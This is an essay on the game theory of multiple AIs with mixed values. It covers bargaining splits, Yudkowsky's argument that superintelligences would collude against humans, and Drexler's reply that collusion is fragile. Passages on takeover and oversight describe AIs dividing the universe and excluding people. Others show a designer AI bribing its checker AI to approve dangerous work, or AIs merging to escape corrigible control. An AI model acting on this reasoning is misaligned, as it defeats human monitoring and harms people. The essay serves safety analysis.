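Suppose ten equally strong AIs have 100 units of resources to divide. A fight would destroy 20 units and leave the other 80 to one of them at random. Nine of the AIs don't care about people, and each values only the units it spends on its own project. The tenth cares about people and values each unit that supports free human life. Fighting is worth 0.1 × 80 = 8 units to each AI on average, and an equal split is worth 10, so all ten prefer the split. The split guarantees people 10 units to live freely on, instead of a one-in-ten chance of 80.

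Suppose one of the indifferent AIs is replaced with a false-friendly one, which gains 1 for each unit of safely confined human life and loses 1 for each unit of free human life. An equal split gives it 10 − 10 = 0. Fighting also gives it 0, however much the fight destroys, because its own chance of winning 80 cancels the caring AI's chance of doing the same. Nine AIs still gain from peace, but the false-friendly one has no reason to agree to an equal split.

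The others can get the false-friendly AI to agree by offering it a larger share. The Nash solution, a standard prediction in bargaining theory, is the division that maximises the product of everyone's gains over what they would get by fighting. Here it gives 10 units to each of the eight indifferent AIs, 11 to the false-friendly AI and 9 to the caring AI, so the extra unit comes entirely from the caring AI.

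| The AIs other than the caring one | Free human life | Confined human life |
|---|---|---|
| Nine indifferent | 10 | 0 |
| Eight indifferent, one false-friendly that ignores other AIs' humans | 10 | 10 |
| Eight indifferent, one false-friendly that counts free life as a loss | 9 | 11 |

Losing one unit is not a disaster, but two changes to the example make the outcome much worse. First, the caring AI may also count each unit of confined life as a loss. The two AIs' scores then add up to zero whether they agree or fight, so no agreement leaves both better off than fighting. They would do no worse if they gave up all 20 units and no humans existed, and the indifferent AIs would like that best.

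The second change is to let the AIs agree on how people live as well as on how many resources each AI gets. Suppose the caring AI values a free life at 1 and a half-free life at 0.7, while the false-friendly AI values a confined life at 1, a half-free life at 0.2 and a free life at −1. If they pool 20 units and spend them all on half-free lives, the caring AI scores 14 and the false-friendly AI scores 4. Both prefer this to the Nash division, which gives them 9 and 2, but nobody is fully free. If 0.7 is the right value, this may even be a good outcome for people. But if a half-free life is really worth 0.3, people get the equivalent of 6 units of free lives instead of 9. Watching the caring AI act alone would never have revealed this mistake, because it would always have chosen free lives.

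The false-friendly AI can also offer the indifferent AIs part of its share to exclude the caring one. It would do better with 5 units and no free humans anywhere than with 11 units if another 9 went to free human life. That would leave 95 units for the eight indifferent AIs, or about 11.9 each instead of 10. The indifferent AIs could also have divided the caring AI's units among themselves in the original case, but they had no reason to single it out.

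How much this matters depends on how strongly the false-friendly AI dislikes free life. If it loses d for each unit of free life, an equal split is worth 2(1 − d) more to it than fighting. If its dislike is mild, with d = 0.2, it still gains 1.6 from the split. If d is above 1, it prefers to fight.

A false-friendly AI may also be easier to deal with than Armstrong fears. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* considers animal welfarists, who want less suffering among wild animals, and deep ecologists, who want nature left alone. If the welfarists choose the methods that disturb nature least, each side can get a value of 60 for certain instead of an expected 50 from a winner-takes-all contest. According to the essay, gains like these should be available whenever two sets of values aren't complete opposites. A caring AI and a safety-obsessed one both want people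 not to die of malaria, so they could start by cooperating on that and leave their disagreement about mountaineering for later. An indifferent AI shares no such goal with either of them.

### Shares follow power

The ten AIs got equal shares because they were equally strong. Center on Long-Term Risk compares a compromise with each side's chance of winning a fight, which need not depend on how many AIs are on that side. Suppose one indifferent AI has a 91% chance of winning and the other nine AIs, including the caring one, have 1% each. A split by strength then gives the caring AI 1 unit instead of 10. If the caring AI were the one with the 91% chance, people would get 91 units.

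Giving each AI an equal share would not last anyway, because an AI that can copy itself could enter the negotiation as a million AIs. The share a weak AI can get depends on its chance of winning a fight and on how much damage the fight would do. If the strongest AI were certain to win and the fight would destroy nothing, it would have no selfish reason to offer the others anything. The example also assumes that the AIs keep to the division they agree on, but a strong AI whose lead is growing may be tempted to break the agreement.

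Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* lists several things that could block trade between groups with different values, including threats, intense concentration of power, and a majority banning what a minority wants. It compares such bans to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could see as a ban on the best goods that money can buy. A false-friendly AI would want to ban risky, free human lives, however few resources they used.

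### Whether partial versions of human values could balance out

Some commenters on Armstrong's post thought that false-friendly AIs might work better together. A parliament of indifferent AIs would turn people into raw material for whichever member found it most convenient. In a parliament of false-friendly AIs, one member wants people to be safe, another wants them to have fun and another wants them to spread across the galaxy, so between them they may produce something "not awful". Under many ways of settling disagreements, adding indifferent AIs to this second parliament would only shrink humanity's share.

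Armstrong thought this was a little optimistic. He expected the safety AI and the freedom AI to agree to keep lobotomised people in bunkers, with a tiny part of each brain left running to make the same choices repeatedly, because that would technically count as freedom under the second AI's goals. The commenter replied that among thousands or billions of AIs, others would object, including one that valued whole, experiencing brains and one that ruled out such tricks. But the commenter also saw a problem with giving every AI equal weight, since not stepping on cracks in the pavement might then matter as much as loving another person. Armstrong doubted that the proposal would work but thought it might contain something useful.

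*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this hope. Its main condition is that the user's utility function lies approximately within the convex hull of the AIs' utility functions. In other words, some weighted average of what the AIs want comes close to what the user wants:

U ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1.

If one AI wants safety and another wants freedom, a person who cares equally about both meets the condition, with a weight of one half on each AI. The weights come from the person's values, so an AI obsessed with pavements can have a weight of zero and the condition still holds. Adding AIs with more varied values makes the condition easier to meet.

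The paper proves three results. First, if a perfectly aligned AI would have let the user learn her best action, she benefits just as much from the misaligned AIs in every equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing its own strategy. Second, under a weaker assumption, she benefits nearly as much even if she doesn't reason strategically and only picks better options more often than worse ones. Third, if she tries out the AIs and then chooses one, their competition to be chosen also gives her a nearly optimal result. In simulations of the third case, competition reliably helped the user when the condition approximately held.

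In these results, though, the AIs need something from the person, because she decides what to do or which AI to use. Armstrong's AIs are dividing the universe among themselves and don't need people to choose them. So the theorem is more relevant to advisers and assistants that people can still dismiss than to superhuman AIs that hold power independently. The condition may also fail. If the "freedom" AI only counts repeated choices, no weighted average of its values and the safety AI's captures the value of a free life. If every developer fails to instil a value, every average lacks it too, so the correlated failures that weaken Adk's argument also weaken this one.

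### The good AI in ten

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept something like the first half of Armstrong's thought experiment. They concede that if one AI in ten were good, people would get a tenth of the universe, which is the caring AI's share of an equal split. They think developers are nowhere near that rate, partly because the standard for a good AI is demanding. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, an AI's assurances while it is young are not enough, and flourishing people have to be the most efficient way to satisfy whatever the AI and any AIs it builds are really pursuing.

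If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* also denies that an AI with some human values would give people part of a good future. It describes an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, and so repeats the same "best" day forever. It doesn't predict this outcome, because anyone skilled enough to get that close could probably stop the AI before finishing the job. But it does predict that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. Even people who want to conserve nature might remove the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about it too.

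On this view, most AIs that seem partly caring are false-friendly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to be more hopeful. Natural selection could not have made people directly want to spread their genes, because until recently people had no concept of genetic fitness. AIs, however, plausibly learn concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in training, so their motives are more likely to form around those concepts. That raises the chance of a caring AI, but presumably also the chance of an AI with a slightly wrong idea of harmlessness. If Armstrong is right about near misses, training that produces fewer indifferent AIs and more nearly right ones could make the negotiations harder.

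### Values that hold no power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a multipolar world would turn out tolerably for people if no AI in it cared about them. Some people hope it would, because no single AI would get its way. But if many powerful agents, none of which shares your values, divide up the universe, one may fill its part with paperclips, another with staples and a third with thumbtacks. If you value none of these, you are no better off than with paperclips everywhere. If the agents instead merge their goals and act as one, they become a single powerful agent that still doesn't share your values.

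Carlsmith isn't sure that either outcome is the natural one, and he looks for reasons why having several powers might help. Rivals might keep each agent from pushing its goals to extremes, where slightly different values lead to very different worlds. Or agents that have to live alongside each other, like organisms in an ecosystem, might produce something healthier than a world divided into separate domains, each controlled by one agent. He thinks the second idea deserves more work, but he doesn't see how either would make the future better for someone whose values no agent holds, since that person might dislike the more varied world too.

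His doubt applies most strongly when the agents' values are as alien as making paperclips. He points out that if AIs aim at slightly odd versions of helpfulness and honesty, it is much less clear how hard they would have to pursue those aims before the results became terrible. Several such AIs competing under limits might leave a good deal that people value, but they might also produce the half-way compromises that Armstrong warns about.

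### Whether slight kindness would spare people

An AI that cares about humans may not need to win much in bargaining if the other AIs are even slightly kind. In the discussion of Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argued that it seems odd to be confident that AIs will have almost no such kindness, since they learn from humans and have reasons to appear kind. He said humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want and would collectively give far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting whatever weak agents exist. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

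Soares replied that humans aren't kind in the sense the argument requires. He said he might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the money could instead help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He argued that a mind with a slight wish to help will usually find a similar option that it prefers to helping people on their own terms. Christiano answered that ordinary people who found that a creature hated their help would try another kind of help, and that respect for others' wishes usually includes respect for their autonomy. Much of the disagreement is about whether this respect is natural for minds in general or peculiar to humans. Another participant, who hated factory farming and wished chickens well, admitted that a future without chickens wouldn't bother them.

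Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them, a shift from expecting indifference towards expecting false-friendliness. Someone else in the thread asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty, such as enjoying power over others, and thought they might prefer death to the combined result of its desires. Christiano accepted that an AI might care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and denied only that it would care so little as to use them for their atoms.

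An AI that cares about people may still spend nothing on them. If it gets 1 from each unit spent on its project and a billionth from each unit spent on people, it will maximise its total by giving people nothing. But if its satisfaction is ln x + ε ln h, where x goes to the project and h to people, it will give people a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of its resources, which is about a billionth when ε is a billionth. The AI puts the same weight on people in both cases, but only in the second do its other desires have diminishing returns.

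Even very slight concern for humans may be enough for an AI to spare them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that small motives to spare people exist and are sufficient to stop the expansion from killing most people. If misaligned AIs take over, he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die. He calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, because people would fight back and would not just be killed incidentally as industry spread.

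Greenblatt relies on AIs having to give up very little to keep humans alive, but having several AIs can change that. If AIs are racing to expand and can't coordinate, one that pauses for a month to move people into shelters may lose a large part of its resources to rivals that don't. A slightly kind AI might then decide that it would lose too much by being kind. If the AIs can make agreements, one that cares about humans can easily compensate indifferent AIs for the delay. In the ten-AI example, the caring AI has 10 units to offer, and a billionth of all resources is only a ten-millionth of a unit. It would have to offer the false-friendly AI more, because that AI objects to the way free people live, however few resources they use.

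## Whether twenty superintelligences would check each other or ally against humans

In the ten-AI example, people got a share because one of the AIs wanted them to have it. If none of the AIs cares about people, a deal among them may leave people with nothing. Yudkowsky predicted this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. Point 34 describes twenty superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) that have different goals. Yudkowsky wrote that their natural equilibrium is to cooperate with each other but not with humanity.

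Point 35 concerns plans that set AIs against each other. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The people running them hope the checker will reject a dangerous design, because it has no use for staples. But the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any AI that approves its work. It doesn't have to know what the checker wants, because half the universe is useful for almost any goal. The checker accepts if it can verify the commitment, which Yudkowsky thinks humans could not do. He concludes that sufficiently intelligent AIs can probably act as one agent even when people believe they have set the AIs against each other.

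He explained the reasoning further in the discussion of Drexler's 2022 essay on collusion, the exchange that helped change Adk's mind. Each AI estimates how far the others would cooperate, given the range of minds they might have, and cooperates if the estimate is high enough. The AIs can do this without having similar goals or disliking people. They leave people out because people can't model them in the same way. If people could, he added, they wouldn't need several AIs, because they could negotiate with one or build one they knew would cooperate.

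Thane Ruthenis, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, uses an analogy about people in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*. The police question three suspects separately. Two of them know each other well enough to guess which alibi the other will choose, but neither knows the third. Their stories match, and the third suspect's stands out as a lie, although nobody meant to betray him.

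### When prediction matters

The hope of setting AIs against each other relies on something like the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating but each has a selfish reason not to. Suppose two AIs can take over the world if both keep quiet about the plan, and that each would then get half the universe. If only one reports the plan, people reward it with 0.6 of the universe and the other gets nothing. If both report, they get 0.1 each. An AI gets 0.1 more by reporting whatever the other does, so two ordinary selfish agents would both report.

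Suppose the AIs reason so similarly that they make the same choice with probability m. Keeping quiet is then worth 0.5m and reporting is worth 0.1m + 0.6(1 − m), so keeping quiet is better if m is above 0.6. Some decision theorists object that an agent's choice doesn't cause the other agent's choice, so the agent shouldn't treat the likely match as a reason to keep quiet. Yudkowsky holds that an agent should choose as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons in the same way, a view he calls logical decision theory.

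But people are unlikely to offer 0.6 of the universe to an AI that wants staples. If the reward for speaking up is below 0.5, an AI that expects the other to keep quiet does best by keeping quiet too, so ordinary trust is enough to sustain the conspiracy. The unusual decision theory therefore matters only if people can offer an AI more than the conspiracy would give it. If they can't, the conspiracy depends on how confident each AI is that the others will join.

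### Drexler's case that collusion is fragile

Drexler thinks developers can make this confidence very hard to justify. He set out the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and repeated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Collusion is easiest among a few similar AIs that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and all know this. It gets harder as AIs become more numerous and differ more in their histories, knowledge, situations and roles, particularly if some succeed by exposing the others' mistakes. One-off decisions also make it harder, because an AI has no later chance to reward its partners for keeping quiet.

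Drexler expects developers to want many of these features anyway, since varied proposers and critics give better answers than a single system. He also doesn't assume any limit on the AIs' intelligence. A very intelligent AI would correctly infer that the others are unlike it and that colluding with them is risky.

The number of AIs can matter a lot. Suppose each of twenty AIs would get a twentieth of the universe from a successful takeover, but a single report to humans would ruin the plan. If an AI thinks each of the other nineteen will independently join with probability q, joining is worth 0.05 × q¹⁹ to it. People can persuade it to report by credibly offering more than that.

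| Chance that each other AI joins | Chance that all nineteen join | Share of the universe that people must beat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.83 | 4.1% |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 1.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.07% |

This works only if one defector is enough to stop the plan. If the takeover needs only ten of the other nineteen, it goes ahead 99.8% of the time even when q is 0.8. One commenter on Drexler's essay argued similarly that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors still make large conspiracies harder, and that developers can deliberately make AIs different. The commenter agreed that there were examples on both sides.

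Much of this disagreement comes from the difference between deception and force. A group of AIs that gives people a false answer needs every critic to go along with it, so adding critics helps. A group that seizes power needs only enough strength to win, and may be able to ignore a few objectors. Drexler was mainly writing about whether people could get honest answers from AIs they don't trust, while Yudkowsky was asking who would end up controlling the universe.

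The calculation also treats the AIs' choices as independent. If the other nineteen instead join or refuse as a group, joining at q = 0.8 is worth 4% of the universe rather than 0.07%. The correlated failures described earlier would therefore make collusion more attractive. Drexler accepts that people must sometimes treat several copies of a model as a single source, and he relies on systems that are not copies. One researcher who found his case convincing still thought the strategy needed careful design and large groups of AIs. With only two AIs and few constraints, they expected the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the AIs became more capable.

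### What each side has to show

Drexler claims only that some arrangements of AIs would not collude. He was answering people who say that every arrangement would, and he thought that proving this required something close to a theorem. In 2015, Christiano considered the case for inevitable collusion and asked for its assumptions to be made explicit. In 2022, Drexler said he had still seen no explicit argument for it.

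Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof. He said that a group of twenty superintelligences could include one that would betray the others, or could even consist entirely of AIs that care about people, but he was asking which groups developers can actually produce by training large networks that they don't understand. He accepted that developers might get relatively weak AIs not to cooperate with each other, but asked how those AIs would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler replied that AIs could excel at bounded tasks, such as engineering design and strategic planning, and help people prepare defences before the stronger ones arrived.

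Drexler is right that a few examples of collusion don't show that every arrangement will fail, but developers choosing what to build need to know how likely an arrangement is to work. Another participant made this objection, saying that collusion between copies seemed reasonably likely and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler agreed that such judgments matter, but said that using several different AIs could complement efforts to make each of them trustworthy. A blogger who compared the two views gave Drexler's ideas a 50% chance of providing enough time to find a more stable solution, and doubted that a typical software developer would pay the extra costs without widespread concern about collusion.

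The two men also disagreed about what a superintelligent system would be like. Drexler objected to talking about "superintelligences" as if every highly capable system were a mind with its own long-term goals. He noted that language models learn to predict text and can simulate agents without having an agent's goals. An AI without such goals has no reason to join an alliance in return for half the universe. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because developers have since put much more effort into training models to pursue goals over long tasks.

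### Tossing a coin for the universe

Even AIs with long-term goals will ally only if both gain from the alliance. Jacob Cannell, a longtime LessWrong writer on brains and AI, argued in the same discussion that two AIs with different plans for the universe are in a strictly zero-sum game, and that any alliance between them would last only until one could overpower the other. Another commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, thought this was false in the situation they were discussing, where people might switch both AIs off.

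In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs add up to the same total in every outcome, so one player can gain only if the other loses. In a zero-sum game, that total is zero. The table gives the payoffs to two AIs, A and B, first when their goals are unrelated and then when they are exactly opposed.

| Outcome | Unrelated goals: A, B | Opposed goals: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A gets the universe | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
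| B gets the universe | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| People switch both off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The AIs remove people, then toss a coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

A paperclip AI and a staple AI have unrelated goals. Each gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and 0 if the other AI wins or people switch both off. If the paperclip AI would otherwise be switched off, it loses nothing by giving the staple AI a chance to win. If the two ally against humans and a coin toss decides which of them wins, each has an expected payoff of 0.5, and even a small chance of winning is better for the paperclip AI than being off. The payoffs add up to 1 if either AI wins but to 0 if people switch both off, so the game isn't constant-sum and both AIs can gain from an alliance.

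If B instead wants as few paperclips as possible, a chance p of A winning is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 to A and 1 − 2p to B, so no odds can make both AIs better off than if people switched them off. Yudkowsky agreed that at least one of two such AIs might have a reason to betray the other. But he thought giving AIs exactly opposite goals would be dangerous and would require far more control over their goals than current training provides. Cannell said inverting a goal was mathematically easy, though he didn't think it would be useful.

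Partly opposed goals would still reduce how much people must offer an AI to betray the alliance. If each AI loses k when the other wins, the coin toss is worth (1 − k)/2 to each. With k = 0.9, that is 0.05, so people could win over one AI by credibly offering it slightly more than a twentieth of the universe. With unrelated goals, they would have to offer more than half. This partly supports Drexler's preference for AIs with opposing objectives, provided that training gives them conflicting goals and not just opposing jobs.

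Cannell defended his claim by saying it is very unlikely that nobody gets the universe. He treated humanity as a third contestant and saw no reason to expect two AIs to ally against people more often than people and one AI ally against the other. But even if the total is constant, two contestants can gain at the expense of the third. Under his model, two AIs could therefore still profit from removing people, though they may have no special reason to target people rather than another AI.

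A simple version of his model supports that much. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each have 45 units of strength and people have 10. Each side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength, and the winners divide the universe in proportion to strength. If A joins B, it has a 0.9 chance of getting half the universe, an expected share of 0.45. If it joins people, it has a 0.55 chance of getting 45/55 of the universe, which is also an expected share of 0.45. A's choice then depends on other considerations. Fighting people would probably destroy less than fighting an equally strong AI, and A may find it easier to verify B's promises than a government's. Yudkowsky's argument that the AIs would exclude people depends on such considerations as well as on the gains from cooperation.

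### When some of the twenty care

Cannell thinks that, realistically, at least one of twenty different AIs would be at least partly aligned with people. He expects the partly aligned AIs to form a coalition around their shared concern for humans, and the rest to form a rival coalition out of convenience. He compares the two coalitions to the democratic Allies and the Axis powers in the Second World War. The Axis powers had little in common, he says, and would eventually have fought each other if they had won. He expects the rival AI coalition to split in the same way.

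He also thinks that the caring coalition could be better than any of its members, because their mistakes are unlikely to coincide. Suppose two AIs both want to preserve people, but one wants to remove their capacity for pleasure and the other wants to increase it. A natural compromise is to preserve people and leave that capacity alone. Like the hope that false-friendly AIs would balance out, this argument is weaker if developers' mistakes are correlated.

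Another commenter objected to Cannell's history, noting that the Soviet Union did much of the fighting that defeated Germany and that democracies readily cooperate with autocracies when they have something to gain. Cannell accepted that the coalitions weren't pure. The example shows that shared values can help an alliance, but the other Allies also joined with the Soviet Union, which shared few of their values, because they had a common enemy.

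Yudkowsky's reasoning leads to a different result if some of the twenty AIs care about people. Suppose two care, eighteen are indifferent, and all are equally strong. The two would reject a deal that kills everyone and would have good reason to warn people about it. Instead, as in the ten-AI example, all twenty could agree to split 100 units of resources equally, and the two would spend their combined 10 units on human life. People would benefit even though they still couldn't predict or verify the AIs well enough to join the negotiation.

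The eighteen might try to exclude the caring pair. If they were certain to win, each would get more than its current 5 units as long as the fight destroyed fewer than 10. But the same reasoning would apply to any two of the eighteen, so an AI that helps exclude others has to consider whether it will be next. A general agreement against such exclusions would protect the caring AIs, even though the indifferent ones would sign it to protect themselves. The caring AIs would also need to learn of any plan against people before it was carried out, because the others might kill everyone first and negotiate afterwards.

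If superintelligences are as good at making deals as Yudkowsky thinks, all twenty would prefer one agreement to a wasteful contest between two camps. The rival coalitions Cannell predicts are more likely if Yudkowsky has overestimated how well AIs coordinate, and agreements are hard to make or enforce. That difficulty would also make war between the coalitions more likely.

Yudkowsky could accept that caring AIs would make this difference, since he grants that one good AI in ten might get people a tenth of the universe. But he doesn't expect any of the twenty to care. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether training will produce AIs that care, which coalition theory can't settle.

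Caring AIs might protect people without leaving them in control. One participant told Cannell he still pictured the twenty superintelligences immediately killing humanity and dividing the universe, though he might now like a small part of what they made. Cannell replied that some plausible designs, such as an AI that aimed to increase human empowerment, would keep people alive. That AI might still change people in ways they didn't want. He gave little weight to a future in which humans stayed in charge and used the AIs as services, which is much closer to what Drexler was proposing.

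### An alliance through faster negotiation

Ruthenis thinks that AIs would probably use the advanced methods of cooperation that Yudkowsky describes, but could ally against people even without these methods. He argues that powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker groups together, because they can negotiate with each other more quickly and precisely than the weaker groups can negotiate with them. Each meeting gives the powerful groups another chance to protect their interests, and the weaker groups attend few meetings, so the agreement gradually comes to suit everyone except them.

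He illustrates this with two industrial nations that want to colonise a tribe's land. The nations are old enemies, so a clever member of the tribe offers to help one trap the other in return for protection. The nation considers the offer, which is sensible. But before its next meeting with the tribe, it meets its rival many times and hints at the offer to win small concessions. The rival becomes suspicious, which makes a trap less likely to succeed, and then makes a better offer. The two nations cooperate against the tribe, although they still hate each other more than they hate the tribe.

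The argument applies to people bargaining with AIs if the people can't match what other AIs offer. Ruthenis gives the example of a person offering an AI two extra paperclips for good work while it negotiates with other AIs over star systems. In the coin-toss example, people can outbid an alliance only with a large and believable promise. They may get only one chance to make an offer, while the AIs can improve their offers to each other many times.

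One critic thought Ruthenis had the history wrong. Colonial powers fought each other constantly, and indigenous peoples took sides. The critic thought the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot partly because of which colonisers they allied with. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off by playing both sides. The critic had claimed only that their choice of ally made a considerable difference, not that they generally ended up better off.

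The colonial powers' behaviour supports both views to some extent. European states fought one another and still divided much of Africa and Asia between them. In another discussion, a commenter imagined a Native American prophet who expected the laws and treaties that kept peace among Europeans to protect his own people too. He would have been disastrously wrong. The powerful don't have to be at peace with each other to exclude the weak from their agreements. But the colonial powers did not always act as one, so the analogy cannot support a claim as strong as Yudkowsky's single-agent picture.

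People could do worse than colonised populations did. Conquerors often kept the people they defeated alive because their labour was valuable, and sympathetic priests sometimes helped them, but superintelligent AIs might have no economic use for human labour. In his story, Ruthenis assumes that no AI cares about people for their own sake. An AI that did would be more like a powerful coloniser that wanted the tribe to flourish. When the critic said that partly aligned AIs would form their own coalition, Ruthenis conceded that he hadn't answered the strongest opposing argument.

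Another reader doubted that AIs would negotiate like rival nations. Many software services handle one request, return an answer and keep no memory of it. An AI running this way might assess a patient's treatment and then a building's stability, without knowing who had asked or whether another AI was involved. This removes the repeated meetings that Ruthenis's argument depends on, though the reader didn't claim it would make collusion impossible. It helps less with AIs that work independently for long periods, which are the main subject of this debate.

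### Merging goals

AIs might not need to negotiate repeatedly if they could combine into one. In *trade or merge?* (2008), Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, compared them with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the companies then have to make sure that managers and employees serve the merged company. Dai suggested that merging would be much more attractive to AIs because they could create a third AI to pursue their combined goals.

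Dai drew out two consequences in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). The first concerns the economist Robin Hanson's hope that people could live comfortably on their savings in a world of far more capable robots, if the robots needed the same laws as people to keep peace among themselves. Hanson compares people in that world to retired people choosing a country to live in. They would have few useful skills, so they would want their neighbours to obey the law and respect their property. Dai objects that AIs that could merge wouldn't need laws to keep the peace, and certainly not the same laws that protect people.

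A slower transition might not help. A reader of Yudkowsky's list suggested that AIs that grew up under human laws might keep following them. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that an AI might obey the law only while it was too weak to win a conflict. If it later found a way to kill people without killing its rivals, it could do so and keep working with the other AIs under new rules. This answer assumes that the other AIs wouldn't object. If some of them cared about people, the attacker would risk retaliation or the loss of valuable partners.

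Dai's argument also raises a problem for plans that keep AIs under human control. An AI is corrigible if it lets people switch it off or change how it works. Another AI would be unwise to merge with a corrigible one on equal terms, because people could alter the merged system and break the agreement. Dai concludes that corrigible AIs may be less competitive than AIs that can merge freely. In a mixed deployment, an AI that cares about people but doesn't answer to them may therefore be able to bargain for them, while an obedient AI and its owner may be excluded from the agreement.

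Combining goals also requires more than adding them together. Suppose the twenty AIs merge by giving each goal a weight of 0.05, and each AI's satisfaction is proportional to the resources spent on its goal. If two of them want exactly the same thing for people, human welfare has a combined weight of 0.10, twice that of any other goal, and the merged AI would score highest by spending everything on it. The other eighteen would foresee this and refuse, so the parties would have to agree on each goal's share of resources as well as its weight. If satisfaction instead rose with the logarithm of resources, human welfare would get exactly a tenth of them.

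A participant in an older discussion of AIs merging thought they would find it fairly easy to enforce an agreement but hard to choose a fair one, partly because nobody has clearly distinguished bargaining from extortion. A sceptic about merging agreed that AIs would coordinate better than people, but expected their coordination to improve gradually and noted that current AIs couldn't merge. Gradual improvement would give people more time to respond, but more advanced AIs might still be able to act as one agent.

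### AIs with different owners

AIs need reliable knowledge of one another to merge or make binding promises. One commenter in a discussion of Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* doubted that AIs belonging to different companies would have this knowledge. Most arguments for collusion assume that AIs can inspect each other's code or combine their goals, but a company can examine its own AI and has little reason to let a rival's AI do so. The commenter therefore thought AIs were unlikely to unite across companies against their owners, though companies whose AIs served them faithfully could still cause serious harm.

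The commenter also argued that trust between AIs and trust between people and AIs are related problems. A reliable way for one AI to learn another's goals might also help people learn them, so stories in which AIs easily establish trust with each other while people make no progress on establishing trust with AIs may be unrealistic. Karnofsky replied that people shouldn't take powerful alignment techniques for granted, and that he had been arguing only that AIs could defeat humanity if they aimed to.

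In point 35, Yudkowsky says AIs could coordinate by reasoning about probability distributions over each other's code, so they wouldn't need complete access to it. An AI could consider the kinds of code another AI might have and judge how most of them would behave. Ruthenis adds that AIs may become easier for each other to predict as they improve, because there are many ways to reason badly but good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions. If they are right, secrecy between companies would weaken cooperation without preventing it. In the twenty-AI calculation, even a modest loss of confidence matters if one defector can stop the plan, but it matters much less if the plan needs only ten AIs.

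Secrecy would also make Cannell's caring coalition harder to form. A caring AI that can't show its values looks the same as an indifferent AI that pretends to care to join the stronger side. Cannell suggests that AIs could use cryptographic proofs to demonstrate facts about their goals without revealing everything else. But indifferent AIs could use the same proofs to make agreements with one another. If people could check the proofs too, they could choose AIs that care about them and would need to rely much less on AIs restraining each other.

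## How mixed values could lead to threats and war between AIs

In the ten-AI example, the caring AI and the nine indifferent ones all preferred an equal split to a fight, because fighting would have destroyed resources. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight anyway, and researchers have since applied his answer to AI.

Suppose a caring AI and an indifferent AI both want 100 units of computing hardware. If they fight, the winner takes all 100 and each side suffers damage worth 10 units. The caring AI is stronger and would win with probability 0.6. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 units on average to the caring AI and 40 − 10 = 30 to the indifferent one. Both would prefer any split that gives the caring AI between 50 and 70 units to war. This range is 20 units wide, equal to the total damage the war would do to them.

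Fearon shows that both sides would prefer some range of deals to fighting if fighting itself does each of them some harm, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide the prize finely enough. Different values can therefore explain why two AIs have a dispute, but for them to fight over it, something must also stop them from finding a deal or relying on it.

### Hidden strength

The AIs may disagree about who would win. If the caring AI puts its chance of winning at 0.6 and the indifferent AI puts its chance at 0.7, they will demand at least 50 and 60 units, and no division of 100 units can satisfy both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if their two estimates add up to less than 1.2.

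Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of their chances in a war, so if their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could compare what they know, but each gains from seeming stronger than it is and has little reason to believe the other. Sharing good evidence may also weaken the side that shares it. Before the war of 1904, Japan couldn't show Russia how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. An AI that has found a flaw in its rival's security has a similar problem, because the rival would fix the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

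*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) concludes that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power. How destructive a war would be still matters a great deal. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) is a research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation on preventing conflict between powerful AIs. It describes a model by Fey and Ramsay in which a peaceful settlement exists only if war is destructive enough, because the settlement has to satisfy each side even if that side is secretly as strong as it could be.

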